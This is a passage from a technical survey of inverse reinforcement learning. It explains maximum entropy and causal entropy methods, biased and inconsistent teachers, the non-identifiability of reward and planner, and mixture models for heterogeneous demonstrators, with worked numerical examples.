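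Each destination gives a slightly different MDP, but one set of weights applies to all of them. The 22 features count the miles on each kind of road and the turns of each kind. Ziebart and colleagues considered only a fixed set of reasonably good paths when fitting their model, to save time and avoid loops.

In the test, each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the path between them. One comparison method picked the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which the driver's path scores better than the alternatives by a margin.

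| Model | Distance matched | Trips with at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-level, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy beat the action-level model by 1.49 percentage points of distance. The fourth row helps to explain this lead. It uses the weights that the action-level model learned but predicts the cheapest path, which avoids label bias at the prediction stage and recovers 0.44 points. The other 1.05 points must come from the weights or from how Ziebart and colleagues fitted them. The gap in log-probability means that a typical path was about 2.9 times as probable under maximum entropy. (Ziebart and colleagues describe these as training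 paths in one place and withheld paths in another.)

They report that the improvements are statistically significant at the 1 percent level but don't name the test. They divided the data by trip, so the same driver could appear in both parts, and the study doesn't show how well the weights would predict a new driver's routes. A driver's trips probably also share habits, which would make the 7,403 trips weaker evidence than the same number of independent trips. The comparison tests the action-level likelihood with a single set of weights, not the posterior that Ramachandran and Amir computed.

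If the observer doesn't know a driver's destination, the turns of a trip share a hidden cause other than the reward. A driver who has turned west twice is then more likely to turn west again, even if the observer knows the reward weights exactly. Ziebart and colleagues infer the destination with Bayes' theorem. For a driver who started at A and is now at B, they multiply the prior probability of each destination by the total weight of all paths to it from B, divided by the total weight of all paths to it from A. Suppose a single path leads from A to each of two destinations, one east and one west, and each path has a total reward of −10. After the driver has gone west, the rest of the trip has a reward of −5 for the western destination and −15 for the eastern one. If both were equally likely beforehand, the odds for the western destination are now e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

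### When chance decides part of the path

On a road map, the outcome of a turn is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 method multiplies exp(reward of the path) by the transition probabilities along the path. Ziebart and colleagues justified this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Suppose the commuter can take a road worth 2 or try a drawbridge that boats block on nine mornings out of ten. Getting across is worth 5 and being turned back is worth 0, so the drawbridge is worth 0.5 on average. The 2008 method gives it a value of log(0.1 · e⁵ + 0.9 · e⁰), or 2.76, and predicts that she will try it on 68 percent of mornings. The exponential makes the rare successful crossing dominate the sum, as if the commuter could partly choose whether a boat comes.

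Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the fault to the kind of entropy. Ordinary conditional entropy treats the whole sequence of states as available from the start, although the commuter learns whether the drawbridge is open only when she gets there. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment:

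H = Σ_t H(A_t | S₁,…,S_t, A₁,…,A_t−1)

Maximising this, while still matching the average features, leads to a different set of values:

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) · V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q_soft(s,a))

P(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s))

The model now takes an ordinary average over chance events and uses the logarithm of a sum only for the teacher's choices. Trying the drawbridge is now worth 0.5, and the commuter does it on 18 percent of mornings. An observer who applied the 2008 method to that 18 percent would conclude that getting across is worth about 2 to her, when it is actually worth 5. These equations are the same as those of Rust's 1987 model, apart from the discount factor, but the 2010 paper doesn't cite Rust's model.

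### Why earlier actions drop out

The optimisation allows each action to depend on everything that has happened so far, but in the solution it depends only on the present state (and on the time left, if the task has a deadline). This follows by working backwards from the last step, where only the reward of the final action remains. That reward depends only on the present state and the action, so V_soft at the last step is a function of the state alone. At the step before, the model adds the present reward to the average of these values, and the sum again depends only on the state and the action. The same holds at every earlier step. The likelihood of the record is again a product with one factor per action.

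This argument works only if features add up step by step and the next state depends only on the current state and action. A feature such as "took the same road as yesterday" would make the earlier action matter, unless the observer included yesterday's road in the state.

The maximum entropy distribution assumes as little as possible beyond the known averages, and it may not describe any actual commuter. A commuter who tosses a coin once and keeps to that street forever has the same expected features as one who tosses it every morning. The maximum entropy solution matches the second commuter, because an observer who knows only the averages has no evidence of a habit. Ziebart and colleagues support this choice by proving that their distribution has the smallest possible worst-case prediction loss among models based on the averages and the transition probabilities. This guarantee covers predictions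 of the teacher's actions, but not the accuracy of the inferred reward or of a posterior computed by counting every habitual trip as new evidence.

A simulated chase on a four-by-four grid tested the causal model against the older treatment of randomness. Three agents took turns to move, each with its own chance of a failed move and its own liking or dislike for the company of the others. Across six settings, with five training trajectories each, the causal model predicted the agents' actions consistently better. The agents picked a random planning horizon and acted optimally for it, rather than following the causal model, so the test wasn't designed to favour that model.

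### One frame for the competing methods

By 2008 there were enough IRL methods for a common description to be useful. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) described five of them as ways to minimise a dissimilarity, a measure of how badly a reward fits the record. In their own 2007 method, policy matching, the dissimilarity is the squared difference between the teacher's observed action frequencies and the Boltzmann probabilities. For maximum entropy IRL, it is the average negative log-probability of the recorded trajectories, which they explicitly treat as independent draws from one distribution. They thought it debatable whether maximum entropy IRL counts as IRL, since it never uses an optimal policy.

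Neu and Szepesvári tested the methods on sentence parsing, treating each grammatical rule as an action and its score as a reward. On a single test set, policy matching reduced errors by 26.46 percent and maximum entropy by 20.73 percent. When they repeated the comparison with different divisions of the data, they found no significant difference. Policy matching uses action-level probabilities, so the bias that Ziebart and colleagues criticised did no measurable harm in this task.

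In 2011, Choi and Kim rewrote several of these methods as searches for the most probable reward. They made the likelihood proportional to exp(β · f(D,R)), where f scores how well the reward R fits the data D. Each method has its own f and prior.

| Method | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from trajectories | Teacher's value minus the best possible value | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss term | The same difference, or its square | Gaussian |
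| Policy matching | Minus the squared difference in action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | Log-probability of the trajectories | Uniform |

The four scores accumulate evidence differently, which the frame obscures. The first three use averages or frequencies, so copying every demonstration ten times leaves them unchanged and the posterior stays as wide as before. The maximum entropy score is a sum over trajectories, so the same copying makes it ten times as large. It is the only one of the four that multiplies the probabilities of separate demonstrations.

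Choi and Kim then varied the likelihood and the prior separately on simulated grids. On a grid of 576 squares with 36 features, the weights estimated by maximum entropy with a uniform prior were a distance of 6.05 from the true weights. With the correct Gaussian prior, this error fell to 0.83. With that prior, the Boltzmann, maximum entropy and policy-matching likelihoods led to similar losses of reward (0.16, 0.19 and 0.17). The likelihood mattered more on a grid of 1,024 squares with as many features, where the losses were 0.87, 1.88 and 1.21. The prior helped so much partly because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from the same kind of distribution.

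They also simulated a driver who likes speed on a small racetrack. The driver needed 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal. A policy based on the most probable reward needed 24.8, and one based on the posterior average needed 33.0, because the average gave speed too much weight relative to finishing. For a slow driver, both estimates led to the right policy.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

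Each method in the table usually represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, which can't express some simple preferences. Suppose a driver enjoys speed except near a police car. Driving fast is worth 1 on an open road and −1 near the police, and driving slowly is worth 0 anywhere. With one weight for speed and one for the police, the first two values require weights of 1 and −2. Driving slowly near the police would then be worth −2 instead of 0. A designer could add a third feature for the combination, but would first have to guess that the combination matters.

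Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, removed the need for this guess in 2011. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. A kernel determines how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated before the observer sees any data. With a single feature x, the correlation is

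exp(−½ · λ · (x − x′)²)

With λ = 1, states whose features differ by 1 have a correlation of 0.61, and states whose features differ by 3 have a correlation of 0.01. If λ is close to zero, the feature hardly affects the reward. The program learns a separate λ for each feature along with the rewards, so it also learns which features matter.

This changes only the prior. For the likelihood, Levine and colleagues use the maximum entropy model in its action form, with one factor exp(Q_soft − V_soft) for each recorded action. The prior makes the rewards of different states strongly dependent, but the actions are still independent given the reward and the states. The program returns the most probable reward and kernel settings instead of a full posterior.

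In one experiment, coloured objects were scattered over a 32-by-32 grid. The reward was positive on squares near both a first and a second colour, negative on squares near only the first, and zero elsewhere. With 16 or more example paths, the Gaussian process method found rewards whose policies were as good as those for the true reward, including on new grids. Maximum entropy IRL with a weighted sum did worse however many examples it had. The simulated teachers followed the maximum entropy policy, which matched the likelihood exactly.

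In a harder test, people drove in a simulator and tried to go as fast as possible without speeding near police vehicles. The Gaussian process method again came closest to the intended behaviour, and it did about as well with human demonstrations as with simulated ones. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model describes human mistakes reasonably well. They also say they chose tasks that are difficult for weighted sums, and they expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when the designer already has the right features. Their likelihood can have several peaks, so the program sometimes had to restart from random settings to find a good one.

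## 2009 to 2026: teachers who are biased or mistaken

The Boltzmann rule can also serve as a theory of how people work out what others want. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested this theory in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). They showed 16 volunteers short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. They told the volunteers that the dots were aliens, that each was heading for one of the goals, and that they could pass through gaps in walls but not through walls. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

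In one animation, an alien walks around the end of a wall. If the wall is solid, this is a sensible route to either goal A or goal B. If the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B would have gone through it, so B becomes less likely. The volunteers also rated B less likely when the wall had a gap.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. In the simplest, an alien has one fixed goal and chooses its moves by the Boltzmann rule. In the others, the goal can change after any move, the alien can have a subgoal on the way, or its goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. The model with changing goals fitted best and predicted the ratings very accurately, with β = 2 and a 25 percent chance of a change after each move. A goal then has only about a 6 percent chance of lasting ten moves without a change, so early moves soon become weak evidence of the current goal. The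 moves are independent given the goal at each moment, but not given only the starting goal.

These results concern how people interpret behaviour. The researchers designed the aliens' paths, so the ratings don't show that people themselves act according to the Boltzmann rule.

### Temptation and false beliefs

Someone who smokes every day may wish to quit. An observer who treats all mistakes as random will conclude that this person wants to smoke, because a random mistake wouldn't happen every day. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use this example to argue for including people's biases in the likelihood.

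One bias they model is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 55 and $100 today is worth 100, so the person takes the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind on day 30. The ordinary discount factor γ never causes this reversal, because it shrinks a reward by the same proportion for each day of delay.

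The probability of an action is still proportional to an exponential of its expected utility, which is now

EU(s,a,d) = U(s,a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′,a′,d + 1)]

where U plays the part of the reward and a′ is the next action the agent expects to take. A "Naive" agent predicts a′ as if its present view of the options would last. A "Sophisticated" agent knows that it will be tempted and predicts a′ correctly.

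In one of their examples, an agent eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. A woman values a café meal at 18 and donuts at 10, and her discount rate, k, is 1. On Monday and Wednesday, the only way to the café leads past the donut store. At the store's door, donuts are worth 10 to her, while the café meal is still two steps away and worth 18/(1 + 2), or 6, so she eats donuts.

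On Tuesday she can also reach the café by a seven-step detour that avoids the store. From her starting point, donuts are four steps away and worth 10/5, or 2. The café meal is worth 18/8, or 2.25, by the detour and 18/7, or 2.57, by the direct route. A Naive agent would take the direct route and end up eating donuts. This woman is Sophisticated, so she takes the detour.

A standard observer, who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and no discounting, compares her true reward with the reverse, in which donuts are worth 18 and the café meal 10. If she prefers the café, both donut dinners are mistakes. Each lowers her reward by 8 and has a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Her detour has a probability of one half, because both routes reach the café. If she prefers donuts, only the detour is a mistake. The odds are therefore about 6,000 to 1 that she prefers donuts. An observer who knows that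 she is Sophisticated with k = 1 gives the three choices a combined probability of 54 percent if she prefers the café and 9 percent if she prefers donuts, so the odds are 6 to 1 that she prefers the café.

Both observers multiply one probability per choice, which the second can do because they know k. If k is unknown, it is a hidden cause that the choices share, as an unknown β is. Evans and colleagues infer k together with the utilities, the noise, the agent's beliefs and whether the agent is Naive or Sophisticated. With so much unknown, their model gave the café a probability of only 59 percent in the original example, while a model without time inconsistency favoured the donut store.

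Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54 percent said that the agent preferred the café. With so few people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points (the paper reports 7), so this hardly shows that a majority would agree. It does suggest that people don't infer preferences simply by counting meals.

False beliefs can also explain the detour. If it passes a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, and the observer should then raise their estimate of how much the agent likes noodles. Evans and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs as a probability distribution and update it by Bayes' theorem as the agent sees more. When 40 people explained the detour in their own words, without being told what the agent knew, their three most common kinds of explanation matched the three that the model rated highest. This is limited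 evidence that the model is correct, since the people could be wrong too.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study teachers who start out suboptimal and improve with experience while the observer watches, for example by converging to a Boltzmann policy. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring such a teacher's reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

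### When a bias helps the observer

A biased teacher can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one. Suppose the street is worth either 1 or 3 more to a commuter than the park. A rational commuter takes the street every morning in both cases, so an observer can't tell which is true. A Boltzmann commuter with β = 1 takes it on 73 percent of mornings in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so an observer who watches enough mornings can tell the two cases apart.

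*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves that, in a family of tasks with one state and two actions, a Boltzmann teacher's policy identifies exactly which candidate reward is true, while a rational teacher's policy gives no information about it. The observer must know the Boltzmann teacher's β, because raising β has the same effect on behaviour as scaling up the rewards.

Short-sightedness can help the observer in the same way. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four candidate rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their reward. Those who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The observer, who knew the planning horizon, typically gave the true reward a probability of 50 percent for a horizon of three steps, 44 percent for five, and 25 percent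 for seven, which is the same as guessing at random among the four.

They also simulated eight departures from rational planning in 20 random MDPs, including optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and hyperbolic discounting. With 30 observed actions, seven of the eight, when set to some strength, led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. This comparison favours the biases because it uses the best strength of each, and many other strengths made the inferences worse.

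Each of these biased planners turns a reward into a fixed policy, so an observer who knows the planner can still multiply the probabilities of the actions. Errors that recur through habit are different, because one choice then affects the next. An observer who assumes the wrong planner can do worse than one who ignores the demonstrations and keeps the prior, as Chan and colleagues found when their observer assumed that biased teachers were Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than that assumption.

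### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it is impossible to infer both a teacher's reward and the teacher's bias from demonstrations without further assumptions.

A person's policy π can be modelled as the result of a reward R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, π = p(R), so it contains all of the person's biases. The observer sees only π. For any reward, some planner leads to the observed policy, because a planner could produce that policy whatever reward it was given. The observer therefore can't rule out any reward from the policy alone.

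The cat that always heads for the kitchen may like the kitchen and plan well. It might instead hate the kitchen and always pick the action that is worst for it, or want nothing and go there by reflex. These explanations correspond to a rational planner with reward R, an anti-rational planner with reward −R and an indifferent planner with a reward of zero, which all produce the same policy.

The last two cats seem far-fetched, but a preference for simple explanations can favour the intended explanation over them only slightly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Describing the anti-rational cat takes the same program as the rational one plus two reversals, one for the planner and one for the reward. Describing the indifferent cat takes a program for the policy and almost nothing else. The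 program for the intended explanation can't be much shorter than that, because adding a few symbols to it gives a program for the policy.

This argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture, that the intended explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. They reason that a full account of human biases would contain a lot of detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate or wine, and that people disagree about what is rational. Both reasons are plausible, but even without them, a preference for simplicity would not single out the intended explanation.

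More demonstrations don't help, because the observer in the argument already knows the teacher's complete policy. In the example of the commuter's five mornings, suppose the observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she is anti-rational, meaning that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule as if her reward were reversed. An anti-rational commuter who wants greenery takes the street on 73.1 percent of mornings, just like a rational one who wants to save time. After five street mornings, the probability of "time" is 89.5 percent instead of 99.3 percent, and it can't rise above 90 percent no matter how many more follow.

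If a teacher is optimal, watching them in new tasks can narrow down their possible rewards. But it can't distinguish the two commuters, because the reversed planner and the reversed reward cancel out in every task.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. They point out that people often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, so people must already share such assumptions. The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is one such assumption, and it excludes the anti-rational commuter by definition.

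Knowing how a person thinks could also help an observer infer what they want. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call is consistent with both explanations, but an observer who could follow her reasoning and interpret it correctly would know which was true.

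### Two ways to learn the bias

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make few assumptions. They assumed that the teacher plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added either the assumption that she is close to optimal or the assumption that the observer knows her reward in some of the tasks.

In both versions, a neural network represents the planner. It takes a map and a reward and computes a policy in steps that resemble the repeated substitution used to find Q*. When some rewards are known, the program first adjusts the network until it turns those rewards into the teacher's policies. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network's policies match the teacher's. When no rewards are known, the program first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then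 adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with rewards in seven squares. There were 12 simulated teachers: an optimal one, five biased ones (naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident about the outcomes of their moves), and a noisy version of each. The program received the teacher's complete policy in 8,000 grids. In the known-reward version, it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. The table shows how much reward a learner could collect by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages for the six teachers with noise and the six without are calculated from Shah and colleagues' results for each teacher.

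| Model of the teacher | Without noise | With noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal teacher | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann teacher | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learned from near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, no learning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Both learning methods did better overall than either fixed assumption. But for teachers without noise, learning the bias gained almost nothing over assuming they were optimal. The clearest gains were for noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the method with known rewards collected nearly 99 percent of the maximum, compared with about 76 percent under the Boltzmann assumption. Without the near-optimal start, the method with no known rewards collected only 2.6 percent, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's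 argument.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the teacher's bias helps much less than replacing an exact planner with a network hurts. They base this on results for the optimal teacher, where an exact planner reached 98.1 percent and the network with known rewards reached 86.9 percent. The exact planner also did better with each of the five biased teachers that acted without noise. But it often failed with noisy teachers, collecting only 8.7 percent for the plain Boltzmann teacher, so their conclusion depends on how consistently the teacher acts.

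In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer rewards without a model of the planner. They train a network on many tasks with known behaviour and rewards to predict a state's reward directly from a set of demonstrations. They prove that, given unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and successful training, its predictions converge to the average reward under the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that the optimal policy for this average reward has the highest expected return.

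This method gives the network all the demonstrations of a task together instead of multiplying their probabilities, and the proof doesn't require the demonstrations to be independent given the reward. If teachers in the training data tend to repeat themselves, the network can learn that a fifth repetition adds little information. But the new teacher's behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training data.

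Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations per task and 10,000 states per task labelled with their rewards. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the demonstrations showed it only reaching towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the teacher scored 0 or less.

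The method also worked well for teachers who consistently aimed for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from it, as when a teacher aimed for the goal's mirror image. Such a teacher resembles the anti-rational cat, and the method detects the reversal from the known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the new method did at least as well as their known-reward method for every teacher.

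The method needs a lot of data. When the demonstrations showed the arm circling a wrong position, cutting the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each reduced the score from 0.93 to 0.50 for reaching and from 0.78 to 0.02 for picking up and placing an object. The network also sometimes predicted high rewards in states that the training data didn't cover, and the learner then pursued those false rewards.

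The teachers in both studies were programs, and the researchers knew their rewards because they had set them. For human teachers, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest estimating the training rewards from sparse ratings, stated preferences or facial expressions. An observer would then need a model of how those signals relate to what people want.

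## 2011 to 2026: demonstrations that share more than a reward

A driver who plans only three steps ahead is biased, but an observer who knows this can still multiply the probabilities of her actions. The multiplication goes wrong when the demonstrations have a common cause that the observer doesn't know, such as a habit or the teacher's level of skill. Call this shared hidden cause z. If the demonstrations are independent given both the reward and z, the observer should work out the product for each possible z and then take the average:

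P(D|R) = Σ_z P(z|R) · P(d₁|R,z) · … · P(dₙ|R,z)

An observer who averages over z before multiplying the demonstrations' likelihoods gets the ordinary product, which treats the teacher as if she drew a new z for every demonstration. Multiplying before averaging generally gives a different result, unless z has no effect on the demonstrations or the observer already knows z.

### A commuter with a habit

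The invented commuter takes the street instead of the park path with probability 0.731 under "time" and 0.269 under "greenery". If she decides afresh each day, five street mornings raise the probability of "time" from 50 to 99.3 percent. If she instead decides only on the first morning and then repeats her choice without thinking, five street mornings are as probable as one under each hypothesis. The probability of "time" then rises only to 73.1 percent, however many mornings are observed.

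The observer usually won't know whether she has such a habit. If there is a 10 percent chance of one under either reward, then

P(five street mornings | time) = 0.9 × 0.731⁵ + 0.1 × 0.731 = 0.261

P(five street mornings | greenery) = 0.9 × 0.269⁵ + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.028

The odds are about 9.3 to 1, so "time" has a probability of 90.3 percent. With a 50 percent chance of a habit, the five choices have a probability of 0.470 under "time" and 0.135 under "greenery", and the probability of "time" falls to 77.7 percent. Most of the change comes from the higher probability under "greenery". A commuter who loves trees and decides afresh each day will rarely take the street five times in a row, but one with a habit only has to choose it once.

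| Street mornings in a row | No habit possible | 10% chance of a habit | 50% chance of a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 91.3% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.3% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 80.7% | 74.2% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 73.6% | 73.2% |

If the observer allows for a habit, the probability of "time" first rises and then falls as the person keeps making the same choice, because a long unbroken run is better evidence of a habit than of either reward. After the person takes the street twenty mornings in a row, the observer raises the probability of a habit from 10 percent to 98 percent, and the twenty mornings provide little more evidence about the reward than one choice would.

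A single park morning would rule out the habit. After four street mornings followed by a park morning, the probability of "time" is 95.3 percent, higher than after five street mornings. For an observer who uses the ordinary product, the same park morning lowers the probability from 98.2 to 95.3 percent.

### An uncertain policy

In 2011 Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used the teacher's policy as z. Their model has a prior over rewards and, for each reward, a prior over the policies a teacher with that reward might adopt. The teacher's actions are independent given her policy, but not given the reward alone.

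The reward affects the actions only through the policy, so an observer who already knew the policy would learn nothing more about the reward from another demonstration. To infer the reward, the observer would only need to consider how likely a teacher with each reward is to adopt that policy.

The model accepts almost any prior over policies, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis mention one based on how far a policy falls short of the best. But their experiments considered only Boltzmann policies with an unknown β. Because β sets how careful the teacher is in every state, these policies can't represent a teacher with a bad habit in one particular state.

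Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also tried a larger model for tasks in which the rewards are partly random. It infers the sequence of rewards that the teacher received, along with her reward function and β. Its policies were only sometimes better than the teacher's, while the basic model's were consistently better. They attribute this to the extra quantities the larger model has to estimate.

### Several rewards in one set of demonstrations

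The demonstrations may come from people who want different things, or from one person who wants different things at different times. An observer who fits a single reward to all of them may get an average that doesn't describe what anyone wanted at any time. In a mixture model, each trajectory has a hidden label, shared by all its actions, that identifies which of several rewards produced it. The trajectories are independent given the rewards and the proportion of trajectories that each reward produces.

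Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, credit Babes-Vroman and colleagues with a 2011 mixture model in which the observer fixes the number of rewards in advance. In the same year, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf published a multitask model in which each teacher has her own reward and policy, drawn from a common distribution that the observer also has to infer. Teachers are independent given that distribution, and each teacher's actions are independent given her own policy.

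Suppose that 90 of the first 100 commuters in a town clearly prefer to save time. Before seeing the next commuter travel, the observer should put the probability that she also prefers to save time at about 90 percent. If she walks through the park on her first morning, this falls to about 77 percent. An observer who treats her reward as independent of everyone else's would go from 50 to 27 percent. The common distribution helps most with people the observer has seen only briefly, but it also makes an unusual person look more ordinary than she is.

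In 2012 Choi and Kim used a prior called a Dirichlet process, which doesn't fix the number of rewards. It is usually explained with the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables one at a time. Customer i joins a table that already has c customers with probability c/(i − 1 + η), and starts a new table with probability η/(i − 1 + η). Popular tables attract more customers, and a larger η leads to more tables.

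Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), applied this process to the individual actions within a demonstration. The customers are actions and the tables are subgoals. Each subgoal is one state with a positive reward, and all other states have a reward of zero. The teacher picks each action by the Boltzmann rule for its subgoal. This suits a cat that walks to the kitchen to eat and then back to the bedroom to sleep, because under a single reward one of the two trips would have to be a series of mistakes.

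In the same three-room flat, with η = 1, β = 1, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at each subgoal, the cat has made three moves assigned to the subgoal "kitchen" and now goes from the hall to the bedroom. The existing subgoal has a prior probability of 3/4, but a cat heading for the kitchen would make this move only about 15 percent of the time. A new subgoal has a prior probability of 1/4, and the move has a probability of 50 percent when averaged over the three rooms that could be the new subgoal. The products are 0.115 and 0.125, so a second subgoal is already slightly more likely than a lapse on the way to the kitchen.

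The actions are independent given their subgoals. When the subgoals are unknown, the actions are only exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probability of the record, though each action is still evidence about the others. Michini and How accept this weaker property because it keeps the inference manageable, but their model therefore leaves out people's tendency to stick with one subgoal for a while before turning to the next. In the model, a sixth move towards the kitchen is just as likely after five in a row as after five scattered through the record.

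Their formula for revising a subgoal adds the probabilities of the actions at a table, although the independence they assume calls for multiplying them. The sum may be a misprint, but using it would change the results. Suppose one subgoal gives two moves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5. Both sums are 1, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25.

Katupilla and Lakshminath apply the Dirichlet process to whole trajectories. Their program repeatedly reassigns each trajectory to a group and then adjusts the groups' rewards. The probability of choosing a group is proportional to its size times the probability of the trajectory under its reward. They simulated two types of teacher on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects, with ten trajectories from each type. The program found two groups and sorted all 20 trajectories correctly.

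This result is weaker than it sounds. One type was supposed to seek red objects and avoid blue ones, and the other the reverse, but the default grid contained no blue objects, so the program only had to tell teachers who approached red from teachers who kept away from it. The inferred reward weights were also far from the true ones. With both sets scaled to length 1, the average distance between them was 1.355, compared with 1.414 for two unrelated (perpendicular) sets. When Katupilla and Lakshminath added a third type of teacher, the sorting score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, fell to 0.58, or 0.48 on a grid that had all the necessary colours. Teachers of different types often walked the same paths, and no prior can separate them when they do.

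They divided the work among several processors, reasoning that the trajectories' labels are independent given the rewards. This would be true if the observer also knew the proportions of the types, but in their formula the label of one trajectory depends on how many others are in each group. With 16 processors, the sorting score for two types fell to 0.035. They attribute the drop to the step that merges the processors' results, because it often counted one group as several.

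### Teachers with different skills and styles

Tennis players all want to win, but some rush to the net and others wait for their opponent to make a mistake. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use this example to introduce a model in which each strategy i has its own reward:

R_i = R_task + α_i · S_i

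R_task is the same for everyone, S_i is the extra reward for using strategy i, and α_i sets its weight. The observer knows which strategy each demonstration used, so it doesn't have to average over a hidden label. The trajectories are independent given the task reward and the strategy rewards. A penalty on the size of S_i moves any reward the strategies share into R_task.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with 20 strategies for keeping it upright. The inferred task reward correlated at 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for a method that fitted one reward to all the demonstrations. For a one-legged robot that could hop or crawl, the figures were 0.943 and 0.89. But they had created the strategies by adding a bonus for variety to the task reward, so the simulated teachers' rewards had the same form as those in the model.

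They also asked ten people to guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes. The robot learned all three and hit 83 percent of the balls. With topspin, its best stroke, it successfully returned 90 percent. Nobody knows the ten people's true rewards, so these results measure how well the robot played, not whether the inferred rewards were correct.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) also models differences in skill. Teacher i acts on the reward weights θ + ε_i, where θ is the shared reward and ε_i is her personal error about it. A large ε_i leads her to repeat the same mistake. She also has her own rationality coefficient β_i, and if it is small, her mistakes vary from day to day. Given θ and these personal quantities, the trajectories are independent, so the likelihood is again a product.

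The demonstrations depend on θ and ε_i only through their sum, so they can't separate the two. Suppose that three commuters act as if the street were worth 2, 1 and −1 more than the park. The shared value might be 1, with errors of 1, 0 and −2, or 0, with errors of 2, 1 and −1. Each morning's choices have the same probability in both cases, so watching the commuters for longer won't help. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that their likelihood allows the program to set the shared reward to zero and explain everything by personal errors.

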